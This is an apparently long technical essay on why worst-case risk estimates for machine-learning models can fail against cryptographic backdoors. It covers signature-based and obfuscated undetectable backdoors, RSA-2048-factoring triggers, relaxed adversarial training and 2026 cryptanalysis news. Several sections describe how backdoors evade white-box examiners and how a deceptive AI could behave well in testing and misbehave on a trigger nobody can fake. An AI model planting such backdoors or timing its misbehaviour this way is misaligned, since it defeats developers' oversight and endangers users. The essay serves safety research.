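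The definition of an undetectable backdoor guarantees that honest and backdoored models are hard to tell apart, but it doesn't guarantee that they differ in V. Suppose honest training already produces classifiers that anyone can fool on any input with a well-known attack. A "dishonest" trainer could then run honest training unchanged, hand out an empty key, and use the well-known attack as the Activate algorithm. This meets the definition with ε = 0, but V is the same for both models.

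White-box undetectability even limits how large the gap can be. For any public sampler A fixed before training, an examiner can run A on the weights, give the resulting input to the model and apply the catastrophe detector C. If C is efficient, this procedure is an efficient test, so A's success rates on honest and backdoored models differ by at most ε. V for public samplers, averaged over training runs, is therefore almost the same for both kinds of model. A gap must come from something the examiner lacks, such as the backdoor key or a trigger written into the sampler's code.

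For the family of all small circuits, a gap exists only if nearly all honest models have no failing inputs, because a single failing input makes V equal to 1. If every honest model has a failing input, an estimator that always outputs 1 is correct.

Honest training produces no backdoor key, so even when samplers are allowed to hold a key, an adversary facing an honest model can do no better than a public sampler. The gap between the backdoored and honest models is therefore the advantage the key gives. Its size depends on the backdoor, and undetectability alone does not guarantee that it is large.

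### Certifying robustness

Goldwasser and colleagues published the first version of this argument in 2022. They imagine a training algorithm whose classifiers have no adversarial examples. If that algorithm has an undetectable backdoor, a dishonest trainer can produce a classifier that has an adversarial example for every input, and no efficient algorithm can distinguish it from a robust one. They call this a significant roadblock to certifying robustness and argue that it applies to any future robust training algorithm.

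This is the reduction with a = 0 and b = 1. The sampler receives an ordinary input and may change it slightly. A catastrophe occurs if the classifier's answer changes.

The conclusion assumes that the robust training algorithm has an undetectable backdoor. The paper's most general construction, which uses digital signatures, works for every training algorithm but is only black-box undetectable, so it defeats certifiers that can only query the classifier. The white-box constructions apply to particular networks with one hidden layer, and the paper does not prove that honest versions of these networks are robust. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that the paper also does not analyse whether people without the key can find adversarial examples that are just as strong. If they can, there may be no value gap.

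Robustness also needs a limit on how much the input may change. According to earlier results cited in the 2022 paper, a random input in d dimensions usually lies within about √d of an input that gets a different label, unless the classifier gives nearly every input the same label. The backdoor in one of the white-box constructions needs a change of only about dᶜ, where c can be any small positive constant. With a million dimensions and c = 0.1, these distances are about 1,000 and 4, ignoring constant factors. An honest classifier might withstand changes of size 4 but not of size 1,000, so a value gap is possible only for limits between the two.

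The premise fails for at least one robust training algorithm. Lange and Vasilyan (2025), in *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals*, describe an algorithm for tasks in which a flat boundary separates the two labels reasonably well. It produces classifiers with a fixed structure, and an efficient verifier can check them as follows:

1. It rebuilds the classifier from the parameters that the trainer supplies, and rejects it if the two versions differ.
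2. For a given input, it estimates how often random noise changes the label, and rejects the input if this happens more than about 10% of the time.
3. It also rejects inputs that lie too close to a boundary between the classifier's internal parts.

Every input that passes is guaranteed to have no adversarial example within the chosen distance. With an honestly trained classifier, all but a small fraction of inputs pass. If a backdoored classifier is indistinguishable from an honest one, almost as many inputs must pass, and it must be robust on all of them. The backdoor can then work only on the small remaining fraction, so there is no large value gap. The user has to trust the trainer about the classifier's accuracy, but not about its robustness.

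This form of the guarantee assumes that randomness does not help polynomial-time algorithms, which is widely believed but unproved. Without that assumption, the user can build the classifier from the trainer's parameters and accept a small chance that the check fails. The larger problem is the running time, which grows roughly as d raised to the power 1/e², where d is the number of dimensions and e is the allowed excess error. For 100 dimensions and an excess error of 0.1, that is around 100¹⁰⁰ steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. The result is still important because it shows that the 2022 argument does not cover every conceivable robust training algorithm.

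### Limits on black-box evaluation

An estimator that can only query a model has less information than one that can also inspect its internals. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) studies models that misbehave when a hidden condition holds. The condition holds for a fraction q of test inputs and a larger fraction q′ of the inputs the model receives after release. The tester wants to estimate the risk after release. The paper's bounds are simplest if the model causes a catastrophe whenever the condition holds and never otherwise, so that this risk is q′.

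Suppose the tester draws m random test inputs and cannot rule out that the model is completely safe. Then the tester's average error in the worse of the two cases is at least (q′/4)(1 − q)^m. With 10,000 test inputs, q at one in a million and q′ at 10%, this bound is about 2.5 percentage points. The proof uses the same midpoint threshold as the reduction above, but compares the test results in the two cases by total variation distance, so the bound holds even for testers with unlimited computing power.

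The true minimum is about twice as large. If the test results reveal almost nothing, the tester gives nearly the same estimate for a model with no risk and a model with a 10% risk. The two errors add up to at least about 10 percentage points, so they average at least about 5. A tester who always answers 5% achieves this minimum.

A second theorem covers testers who choose each query after seeing the previous answers. Here a random hash function selects the triggers, so each new query hits one with probability q, whatever strategy the tester uses. The average error is at least (q/4)(1 − mq), which is a much weaker bound than the first because it contains q in place of q′. With q at one in a million, the guaranteed error is only about one in four million. Randomly selected triggers are also rare among the inputs received after release, unless whoever supplies those inputs knows which ones are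 triggers.

The supplier can hide the backdoor using a *trapdoor one-way function*, which is easy to compute but hard to invert without a secret called the trapdoor. The model reads two strings, x and y, and misbehaves if applying the function to y gives x. Two random strings of n bits match with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so ordinary tests almost never reveal the problem. The supplier has the trapdoor and can turn any x into a trigger by computing a matching y. Srivastava concludes that an efficient tester without the trapdoor has only a negligible advantage in telling the unsafe model from a safe one.

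This depends on the tester being unable to compute the function. Anyone who can compute it can choose y first, work out the matching x, and query the model with the pair. Srivastava states this restriction. An estimator that reads the weights can extract the function from them, so the theorem does not limit white-box estimators.

The proof also needs a slightly stronger assumption than one-wayness. With RSA, the best-known trapdoor function, the number 1 maps to itself under every key, so a tester could trigger the backdoor by querying the pair (1, 1). Combining the function's output with a secret random string fixes this.

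The plain toy model, which stores s openly, provides a black-box separation without cryptography. A tester with m queries finds s with probability at most m/2¹²⁸, while someone who knows s succeeds every time. Cryptography is needed only when the estimator can read the weights.

Srivastava also analyses white-box methods, but assumes that the tester has samples of the inputs the model will receive after release. Such samples make the problem much easier, because running the model on 738 of them and averaging the results would estimate the risk to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. An estimator for V has no such samples from the adversary.

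Srivastava's bounds and the reduction both concern models that someone could construct, and neither gives any reason to think that ordinary training produces such hidden triggers.

### What the argument leaves open

An estimator may have information beyond the weights. With the backdoor key, it could generate triggers and count how often the model fails. A proof that the model was trained honestly could also help. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss cryptographic methods that would let a trainer prove to a client that it ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data. Because their white-box backdoors tamper only with the random numbers used in training, the proof has to cover these too. The client could supply the random numbers, the trainer could prove that it drew them properly, or several servers, at least one of them honest, could generate them jointly. Producing such a proof takes considerably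 more work than the training itself, and the proof offers little protection if the client relies on the trainer to design the algorithm.

The argument also does not rule out estimators that are right only on average. The inequality limits the sum of p_H and p_B, so an estimator can be accurate on nearly every honest model if it is wrong on nearly every backdoored one. If 0.1% of models have a backdoor, such an estimator is badly wrong on roughly one model in a thousand. This may be acceptable if backdoors could arise only by chance, but not if a particular trainer has a motive to plant one.

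It also does not prevent anyone from making V smaller. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) shows that one can sometimes remove the threat of an undetectable backdoor without finding the backdoor. Its methods query the suspect model and draw samples of ordinary labelled data. Some produce a repaired model, and others produce only a corrected answer for one input.

An earlier method from Goldwasser and colleagues averages a model's outputs over random noise added to the input. For models that output a number in a fixed range, this guarantees that nearby inputs get nearly the same output, even if the original model has a backdoor. The guarantee is consistent with the corollary on certificates because averaging removes the value gap for small changes to the input. It covers only changes that are small relative to the noise. Adding more noise extends the guarantee to larger changes but makes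 the model less accurate, and a trainer who knows the noise level can plant a backdoor that uses changes too large for the guarantee to cover.

The reduction applies only to efficient estimators. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) argues for a limit that would remain even with unlimited computing power. But its theorem shows only that a fixed proof system cannot prove that a behaviour is both safe and highly complex, and a safety certificate does not have to prove that the behaviour is complex.

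## A trigger that is the answer to a public puzzle: factoring RSA-2048

An adversary may be unable to find a trigger even when nobody is keeping it secret. RSA-2048 is a public 617-digit number, the product of two large primes, and no one is publicly known to have factored it. Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, used it in an example he called silly. The model picks a cryptographic puzzle, such as factoring RSA-2048, and behaves badly only when its input contains the solution. An adversary who understands this rule perfectly still cannot produce an input that makes the model fail. But once the model is in use, somebody will eventually solve the puzzle, and the model will fail when given the answer.

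The trigger would suit an AI system that behaves well during testing in order to cause harm later, because testers cannot fake it. The Alignment Research Center mentions that such a system might pick a cryptographic puzzle that it predicts someone will solve. The trigger could also be a blockchain of a certain length, which nobody can produce early but which will exist by a roughly predictable date.

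For example, a model could take a number x of up to 1024 bits as input and fail if x is greater than 1 and divides N, the RSA-2048 number. If both primes have 1024 bits, as is usual, exactly two inputs cause a failure, and a random input does so with probability 2⁻¹⁰²³, or about 10⁻³⁰⁸.

The weights can contain N and the division undisguised. An examiner who finds them can even prove that a failing input exists without finding one. If N were prime, dividing 2^(N−1) by N would leave a remainder of 1, so any other remainder proves that N has smaller factors. A laptop can compute the remainder in well under a second, and for a product of two large random primes it is almost never 1.

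This distinguishes the model from the hashed toy model, where no one knows an efficient way to check whether a trigger exists. The harmless control here would be a model that stores a prime number in place of N, and the remainder test can tell the two apart, so the impossibility argument does not apply. The difficulties are deciding which value of V is relevant and training the behaviour away without an example of it.

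### The worst case depends on the date

| Adversary family | V while nobody can factor N | V once someone publishes the primes |
|---|---|---|
| All small circuits | 1 | 1 |
| Public samplers | Almost 0, if the family leaves out programs that nobody can write | 1 |
| Key-holding samplers | Same as for public samplers, unless the trainer has the primes | 1 |
| Describable distributions | 1 | 1 |

V is 1 for the family of small circuits, whether or not anyone knows the primes, because a small circuit can output one of them as 1024 fixed bits. V is also 1 for describable distributions, because anyone could write down the rule "greater than 1 and divides N" before training.

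A trainer who uses RSA-2048 doesn't know its factors, and so can't trigger the failure. A trainer who instead multiplied two primes of their own, stored the product in the model and kept the primes could make the model fail at will. As with the hashed toy model, nobody could tell from the weights whether the trainer knew the trigger.

A public sampler needs only 128 bytes to store one of the primes of RSA-2048. Averaging over training runs ruled out such a program for the hashed toy model, but it doesn't here, because every run can use the same public number and the average failure probability would then be 1. The program exists, but nobody knows how to write it, which is the same difficulty Rogaway described for hash collisions.

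One repair is to fix the program first and then average over the numbers that the puzzle's author might have published. Cryptographers likewise call factoring hard if no efficient program factors more than a negligible fraction of randomly chosen products of two large primes. The other repair is to consider only programs that somebody can write at a given date. This is closer to what a developer wants to know, though it is not a mathematical definition. Under either repair, V is almost 0 as long as factoring is infeasible.

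How long that lasts depends on computing power. The best publicly known method for ordinary computers, the *number field sieve*, takes roughly

exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3)) steps,

leaving out smaller terms. For RSA-2048 this comes to about 10³⁵. A sampler limited to far fewer steps almost never succeeds with this method, and one allowed many more almost always does. A large enough quantum computer would need far fewer, because Shor's algorithm factors numbers in polynomial time.

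Once someone publishes the primes, anyone can use the 128-byte program without factoring RSA-2048 themselves. The model may also fail without an attacker, for instance when a user asks it to summarise a news story about the result. A developer who reports V for this model should therefore state the date, the time limit and the methods that count as known.

### Training against inputs that nobody can produce

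As ARC acknowledges, its training scheme has to cover input distributions that nobody can sample. The one needed here is easy to describe. Let R(x) be 1 if x is greater than 1 and divides N, and let D* be the uniform distribution over all inputs with R(x) = 1. The model's failure probability under D* is

Pr[R(x) = 1 and C(M(x)) = 1] / Pr[R(x) = 1], where x is uniformly random.

The numerator and the denominator are both 2⁻¹⁰²³, so the answer is 1. To get this right, an estimator must account for the fact that R and the model perform the same check. If it treats the two checks as independent, it will compute 2⁻²⁰⁴⁶ for the numerator and return 2⁻¹⁰²³.

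The Alignment Research Center describes the same mistake in a much smaller network. The first layer computes a hard-to-predict bit from the input. The second layer computes the bit again and outputs 1 if the two copies agree, which they always do. A method that models one layer at a time doesn't keep track of how the first copy was computed, so it treats the copies as independent coin flips and estimates the probability of a 1 as one half.

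Dávid Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, doubts that the scheme can handle this kind of trigger. Any distribution people construct before someone factors RSA-2048 will assign the correct factors an astronomically small probability, so even a perfect estimator would report an astronomically small risk. That risk would be too small to affect training, and the model would keep its plan.

Even if the distribution contains only 1024-bit primes, it gives the two correct ones a combined probability of about 10⁻³⁰⁵. The 32-bit floating-point numbers common in machine learning cannot represent positive values below about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer would record the risk as zero. Training on the logarithm of the risk would help only if the model had almost no other way to fail. If other failures had a probability of 10⁻¹² under the same distribution, removing the RSA-2048 trigger would change the total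 failure probability by about one part in 10²⁹³.

The objection is decisive against distributions that a red team can sample today, and against the bell-shaped distributions in ARC's simplest estimation method. It does not apply to D*, which puts all its probability on the two primes. But to write down D*, someone must already suspect that the factors of RSA-2048 are the trigger, and the estimator must then work from a description of D* alone. ARC accepts that it would need more sophisticated methods for this, and Matolcsi knew of no proposal for such a method.

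### Relaxed adversarial training

In ordinary adversarial training, an adversary must produce an input that makes the model misbehave, and training then penalises the model for that misbehaviour. Christiano proposed *relaxed adversarial training*, which makes the adversary's job easier by letting it describe an input instead of producing one. For Christiano's model, the adversary could submit the description "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". Evan Hubinger explores the idea at length in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, partly because some future situations are impossible to predict in enough detail to construct during training.

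One natural penalty multiplies two probabilities:

penalty = Pr[an input that fits the description appears after release] × Pr[the model fails on such an input].

If there is a 5% chance that someone will publish the factors while the model is in use, and the model is certain to fail when it receives them, the penalty is 0.05, which is large enough to train on. It is far larger than the 10⁻³⁰⁵ above because it depends on a forecast of what mathematicians and computers will achieve, rather than on the probability of guessing the factors. Matolcsi's objection about tiny probabilities therefore does not apply here, provided that someone can calculate the penalty.

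The adversary first has to identify the condition that triggers the model's misbehavior. Christiano argues that this may be possible because deliberate harm takes intelligence, and training makes a network intelligent only in the parts it uses on training data. A model that deliberately misbehaves under some condition must therefore check for that condition during training, and the adversary might find the check. But the check could be very convoluted, and no efficient method is known for deciding whether two arbitrary programs compute the same function.

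Somebody then has to judge how the model would behave on an input that nobody has. One suggestion is to let the adversary slightly change the network's internal values. If the network contains a step that amounts to "if this is a factor of RSA-2048, do harm", a small change could make it act as though it had received the factor. But this could also cause false alarms, because a well-behaved model that can predict a hostile AI's actions must be able to work out harmful ones, and a small change might make it take those actions itself. Penalising the model for this could destroy its useful ability to make such predictions.

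The adversary might also describe inputs that cannot exist, such as a nontrivial factor of a prime number. The remainder test rules this out for RSA-2048, but it is harder to rule out for some other puzzles. For example, some input almost certainly has a SHA-512 hash of all zeros, but nobody has proved it.

Even a method that meets all these requirements could stop working when developers train against it. Christiano warns that many rounds of training could remove the failures people can understand and leave the rest. Unless developers have great confidence in their tools, he would rather they treat the discovery of a potentially catastrophic failure as a near miss and seriously rework the project.

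### How hard is factoring now?

V is close to 0 for public samplers only while factoring RSA-2048 remains infeasible, and AI systems made rapid progress on breaking cryptography in 2026. In September, Stephen Weis, an engineer at Anthropic, used the company's Claude model to adapt existing factoring software to graphics processors (GPUs) and factored RSA-896, a similar 896-bit challenge number. The work took ten days and about 30 GPU-years (Eisele, 2026, *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*). It was the second factoring record in 16 days (Ivezic, 2026, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*).

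The GPUs and the adapted software left the basic method unchanged. By the formula above, factoring RSA-2048 takes about 35 billion times as much work as factoring RSA-896, or roughly a trillion GPU-years. Faster hardware and better engineering will not make up that difference soon, although a better algorithm could.

In November, Google DeepMind reported that its AI agents, working with cryptographers, had found cheaper attacks on older systems that use 1024-bit RSA keys. One attack forges digital signatures and the other factors keys. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that keys of 2048 bits or more remained secure. The improvements were modest, and *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* (Antipov, 2026) put them at about four billion queries for a single forgery and a 3.5-fold cut in computing costs.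 A saving of that size would make almost no difference to RSA-2048.

Later that month, rumours spread that an AI company had found a polynomial-time factoring algorithm for ordinary computers. Many people traced the rumours to six AI-generated papers from Google. BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026) explained that those papers proved how long the existing number field sieve takes, without relying on unproven assumptions, but gave no faster way to factor.

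On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged the operators of national security systems to speed up their move to *post-quantum cryptography*, which is meant to withstand quantum computers. The NSA said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems now in use. Tsai (2026) collected the reactions in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*. British officials saw "no immediate threat". Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed, told people to assume that the problem concerned anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, the two main kinds of older public-key system.

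Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. They named no algorithm and are withholding their methods. They said the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, have always existed, and do not affect the post-quantum standards published by NIST. Both companies had planned to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography over several years and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027.

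As of 5 December 2026, there is no public evidence that anyone can factor RSA-2048. Prince's advice and the companies' hurry make it plausible that RSA is one of the weakened systems, but a weakness can greatly reduce the computation an attack needs and still leave the attack impractical. V remains close to 0 for adversaries who rely on published methods. Outsiders can't tell what V is for the few people who know the unpublished ones. If those methods did make factoring feasible, they would work like a backdoor key for every model whose trigger is the factors of a public number, even though no trainer created such a key.

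A public claim to have factored RSA-2048 would be easy to verify. Matthew Green, a cryptographer, points out in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that when an attack runs in a few hours, its discoverers can share the code and let anyone check that it recovers keys. Publishing the two primes would prove the claim, but it would also release the trigger. Developers who factored the number privately could show their models the factors and train the bad behaviour away before the trigger became public.

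### Are lattice problems affected?

Many post-quantum systems rely on *lattices*, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. One of the white-box undetectable backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues also depends on the hardness of a lattice problem. Anthropic's recent papers on lattices contain a new attack, which is unrelated to the weaknesses in the joint statement.

The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, assessed the papers in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The attack targets *structured* lattices, whose extra algebraic regularity makes cryptography more efficient. It needs a quantum computer and runs in *quasi-polynomial* time, about n^(log n) up to constants in the exponent, where n measures the size of each structured part. That grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than 2ⁿ.

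NIST's two main lattice standards, ML-KEM for exchanging keys and ML-DSA for signatures, both use structured lattices. This attack does not threaten them in practice, since it would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations even against their smallest versions. Older attacks need far fewer operations, but still far too many to carry out. The new attack's advantage appears as n grows, while the standards keep n fixed at 256 and gain security by adding more structured parts. CIRG expects improvements to the attack but does not know whether they will make the standards easier to break.

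Anthropic reported no better quantum attack on *unstructured* lattices, and no better attack by ordinary computers on mainstream lattice systems, structured or unstructured. Some of its results strengthen the case for unstructured lattices, which the white-box backdoor relies on. CIRG mentions separate attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers in slightly less than exponential time. These attacks build on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used conjecture that solving certain logical formulas takes time exponential in the number of variables.

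Newer schemes have been tested for less time. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and an improved attack on versions of the AES cipher with fewer rounds of scrambling than the full cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use.

Such discoveries can make V easier to estimate as well as larger. A faster way to solve the mathematical problem behind a backdoor may let an examiner detect the backdoor, which raises ε in the impossibility argument. It may also let an attacker without the key find triggers. Examiners can keep a copy of the weights and test it again later, so a trainer who plants a backdoor today has to choose keys long enough to resist methods nobody has discovered yet.

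## Triggers that only the holder of a signing key can produce

If a trainer stores the product of two secret primes in a model, only those two primes work as triggers, and anyone who sees one in use can copy it. Digital signatures give the trainer a practically unlimited number of triggers, and seeing some of them does not help anyone else make a new one.

A *digital signature* is a string of bits that shows who approved a message. Phones, for example, check the maker's signature before they install a software update. A signature scheme consists of three efficient algorithms:

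- **Key generation** produces a secret signing key and a matching public verification key.
- **Signing** takes the signing key and a message, and produces a signature.
- **Verification** takes the verification key, a message and a signature, and accepts or rejects the signature.

Verification accepts every signature made with the signing key. Cryptographers define security against an attacker that has the verification key and can request signatures on any messages it likes. The scheme is secure if every efficient attacker has only a negligible chance of producing a valid message-signature pair other than those it received. Such schemes exist if one-way functions exist, which is about the weakest assumption in cryptography.

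### A backdoor that opens only for a valid signature

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, if one-way functions exist, a dishonest trainer can add a signature-based backdoor to any classifier, whatever algorithm trained it. The backdoored model treats part of its input as a signature on the rest. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer the trainer wants, and otherwise it gives the original classifier's answer. The weights contain the verification key, and the trainer keeps the signing key as the backdoor key.

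Turning an ordinary input into a trigger changes at most n + 1 bits, where n is the length of a signature in bits. Many commonly used signatures are 512 bits long. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so a trigger could differ from the original image in only about 0.3% of them.

The first of the theorem's two guarantees is that no efficient algorithm that queries the models can find an input on which the honest and backdoored versions differ. To see why, suppose a tester could tell the two models apart. A forger who has only the verification key could train an honest model, use it to answer the tester's queries, and check each query for a valid signature. Until the tester submits one, both models would give exactly the same answers. The tester's advantage therefore cannot exceed its chance of submitting a valid signature, and any valid signature it submits is a forgery.

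Reading the weights doesn't help anyone find a trigger either, because the weights contain only the verification key, which the attacker already has under the definition of security. But someone who reads the weights may notice that the model checks signatures.

The other guarantee is *non-replicability*: seeing triggers does not help anyone make new ones. Let p_real be the success probability of an efficient attacker who has the model and can request triggers for inputs of its choice. To succeed, it must produce two similar inputs that the model labels differently, and the altered input must not be one of the triggers it received. Let p_ideal be the success probability of an attacker who has only the model. For every attacker of the first kind there must be one of the second kind such that

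p_real − p_ideal is negligible in n.

The definition compares two attackers because an honest classifier may already have adversarial examples that anyone can find, and no backdoor can make those harder to find.

The proof shows that an attacker without triggers can make its own. It generates a new key pair, puts the new verification key into its copy of the model, and signs whatever inputs it likes. It then runs the attacker that is given triggers on this copy. If that attacker produces a new input with a valid signature, it has forged a signature, which almost never happens. Any other success does not depend on the signatures, so the same pair of inputs also works on the original model.

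In the bank example, a customer who buys an approval can submit the same application again, but cannot use its signature for a friend's application, because the signature covers the rest of the form. In the hashed toy model, by contrast, anyone who sees the trigger s can use it, although the developer can then block s. Blocking known triggers does little against a signature-based backdoor, because the trainer can always sign another input.

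### The value gap

Suppose that the answer the trainer chooses counts as catastrophic, and that a is the worst-case probability for the honest model.

| What the adversary has | V, honest model | V, backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| The full weights, but no triggers or key | a | At most negligibly more than a |
| One old trigger | a | 1, by using it again |
| The signing key | a | 1 |

The middle row shows a limit of non-replicability. V measures how often an adversary can cause a catastrophe, and reusing an old trigger causes one every time. Non-replicability therefore lowers V only if the adversary needs a new trigger, for instance because the developer blocks old ones or the adversary has to alter one particular application.

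For key-holding samplers, the value gap is 1 − a. This is close to 1 if the honest model almost never fails, but only one half if anyone can make the honest model fail half the time.

Both conditions of the impossibility argument therefore hold for an estimator that can only query the model. If the estimator can read the weights, the advantage ε in telling the two kinds of model apart may be close to 1, in which case the argument no longer applies.

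### Reading the check in the weights

The proof does not require the trainer to disguise the signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge that someone who has the model may be able to tell that it contains a backdoor. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) say in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that the check is easy to find by inspecting the weights.

Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, implemented the idea for image classifiers. Their signature check is a component separate from the network that replaces the network's answer when a signature is valid. They did not have to change how the network was trained, so its accuracy on ordinary images stays the same. But anyone who examines the whole system can see the extra component, and the guarantee holds only against people who can do no more than query the system.

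Once an estimator has found the signature check, it can assess the danger without a valid signature by running the rest of the model as if the check had accepted and testing whether the catastrophe detector C returns 1. In many signature schemes, every well-formed verification key has a matching signing key, so valid signatures exist. The estimator can then report a conditional risk, with V about a if the adversary lacks the signing key and about 1 if the adversary has it.

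The developer can turn this into a single number by estimating the probability q that someone with the key will attack. The overall risk is then (1 − q)a + q. If a is 10⁻¹² and q is 5%, the risk is about 5%, almost all of it from q. As with the hashed toy model, the developer can't estimate q from the weights.

A signature check in a model does not prove that the trainer had bad intentions. Ngo and colleagues use the same mechanism to let owners prove that a model is theirs, to restrict a model to authorised users, and to trace leaked copies. An estimator therefore has to detect the check and also work out what the model does after it accepts a signature.

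The check may also be much harder to recognise than a separate component. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a small four-layer network can verify certain lattice-based signatures. They suggest that such a network would look more like an ordinarily trained one, but they could not prove it undetectable. It is therefore unclear how reliably an examiner could find a well-disguised check among billions of weights.

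A developer also cannot count on further training to remove the backdoor. Most natural versions of the signature check survive it, because ordinary training data almost never contain a valid signature. The same paper proves more generally that any network has an equivalent version, with one extra layer and only a constant factor more weights, that gradient descent cannot change at all. A developer would probably become suspicious if fine-tuning had no effect on a model, but a backdoor does not need to protect the whole network from change.

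### Triggers that nobody can find from the weights

In *Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (2024), Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues built cryptographic backdoors into the weights of transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They call a backdoor *unelicitable* if no efficient adversary can find an input that triggers it, even with full access to the weights.

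This property limits V for public samplers but does not by itself hide the backdoor. The hashed toy model, for example, keeps s hidden, but anyone who understands its weights can see that it checks for a trigger. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) accordingly lists the transformer construction as unelicitable and the signature-based backdoor as black-box undetectable. Eggen and colleagues also note that the transformer construction is not fully white-box undetectable.

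An estimator that recognises the mechanism in such a transformer could report a conditional risk, as it could for a visible signature check. But the mechanism may be hard to recognise because, as Kaneko points out, an examiner can have every weight and still have no efficient way to recover the condition the weights encode.

### What obfuscation promises

To defeat an estimator that reads weights, the trainer has to hide both the key and the existence of the check. Cryptographers approach this kind of problem with *program obfuscation*, which rewrites a program so that its outputs stay the same but nobody can understand how it works.

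Ideally, an obfuscated program would reveal only what one could learn by running it. Reading the weights of an obfuscated model would then be no more useful than querying it, and any black-box undetectable backdoor would become white-box undetectable. But in 2001 Boaz Barak and colleagues proved that no method can achieve this for all programs. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Obfuscation*, explains the main idea of the proof, which is that someone who has a program's code can always run the program on that code, while someone who can only query the program cannot.

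Barak and colleagues proposed a weaker goal, *indistinguishability obfuscation*, or iO. The obfuscator must never change what a program computes. If two programs have the same size and give the same output on every input, no efficient algorithm must be able to tell their obfuscated versions apart with more than a negligible advantage.

For instance, one program might compute (x + 1)² and another x² + 2x + 1. After obfuscation and padding to equal size, nobody could tell which formula the programmer used. The definition does not guarantee that any particular secret in a program stays hidden. But *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026) cites a proof that, for efficient obfuscators, iO is equivalent to the best obfuscation possible. Roughly, any other obfuscated version of similar size would reveal at least as much as the iO-obfuscated program does.

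According to *From Worst-Case Hardness of NP to Quantum Cryptography via Quantum Indistinguishability Obfuscation* (2025), researchers proposed candidate constructions of indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) before Jain, Lin and Sahai built it from long-studied cryptographic assumptions in 2021.

Indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) is guaranteed to make two programs hard to tell apart only if they give the same output on every input. The honest and backdoored models give different outputs on the triggers, so applying iO to a backdoored model does not immediately hide the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore thought that obfuscation alone would not make a backdoor white-box undetectable. They left open whether natural training procedures can have backdoors that are both white-box undetectable and non-replicable.

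### How obfuscation can hide a backdoor

Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) avoid this obstacle in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* by changing what counts as honest training. They assume that an honest company trains a network however it likes and then obfuscates it before release, while a dishonest company also adds a backdoor before obfuscating it. If iO and one-way functions exist, no efficient algorithm can tell the two released networks apart, even by reading all the weights.

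The proof compares the honest and backdoored networks through a third network, using a pseudorandom generator that stretches 128 bits into 256:

1. The honest network has no check, and the company obfuscates it as it is.
2. The intermediate network has a check that accepts an input only if it contains a seed that the generator stretches into a certain stored string. That string consists of 256 random bits. The generator has at most 2¹²⁸ possible outputs, so the chance that any seed matches is at most 2⁻¹²⁸. This network therefore almost certainly computes the same function as the honest one, and iO makes the two indistinguishable.
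3. The backdoored network has the same check, but its stored string comes from a secret seed. Anyone who could distinguish it from the intermediate network could also distinguish the generator's output from random bits, which a secure generator rules out.

If an examiner has advantage at most ε₁ in telling the honest network from the intermediate one, and at most ε₂ in telling the intermediate network from the backdoored one, then its advantage in telling the honest network from the backdoored one is at most ε₁ + ε₂, which is negligible because ε₁ and ε₂ are.

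The intermediate network works much like the control in the toy model, and the backdoored network much like the hashed version. Anyone who examines the toy models can see that both make a comparison, whereas obfuscation makes a network with a useless comparison look like one with no comparison.

Kalavasis and colleagues explain why the trainer uses a pseudorandom generator instead of a logical formula that is hard to solve. Deciding whether a formula has a solution is believed to be hard in the worst case, but the backdoor is undetectable only if the problem is hard for the typical models that a dishonest company would release. If every backdoored model contained the same formula, a tester with the formula's solution written into its code could recognise them all. A pseudorandom generator gives each model a fresh problem that is hard on average.

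The secret seed hides the backdoor, but every trigger contains the seed, so someone who sees one trigger can make others. For classifiers, the construction makes the backdoor non-replicable by also requiring a valid signature, so seeing a trigger is no longer enough to make a new one. The theorem covers networks whose inputs and outputs are numbers between 0 and 1 and whose output changes smoothly with the input. For any margin, however small, the trainer can bring the output within that margin of a chosen value by changing each input number by at most the same margin.

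Both conditions of the impossibility argument now hold even for an estimator that has access to every weight, because the value gap is close to 1 if honest networks almost never fail, and ε is negligible. The conditional risk is no longer informative either. An estimator could always report that V would be 1 if someone held a key to a backdoor in the model, but it would have to report the same for honest obfuscated networks.

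### Language models

For language models, Kalavasis and colleagues prove white-box undetectability under the additional assumption that the trainer can hide a secret message in ordinary text and recover it. The released model contains an honest language model and a malicious one, and the hidden message determines which one responds.

They leave non-replicability for language models as an open problem. A classifier's numerical input has less important digits that can carry a signature for the more important ones, but text has no such clear division. Their language-model backdoor relies on the secret seed alone, so anyone who learns to extract the seed from one trigger could hide it in other prompts. This design protects against an examiner who has never seen a trigger, but not against someone who finds one in the model's logs.

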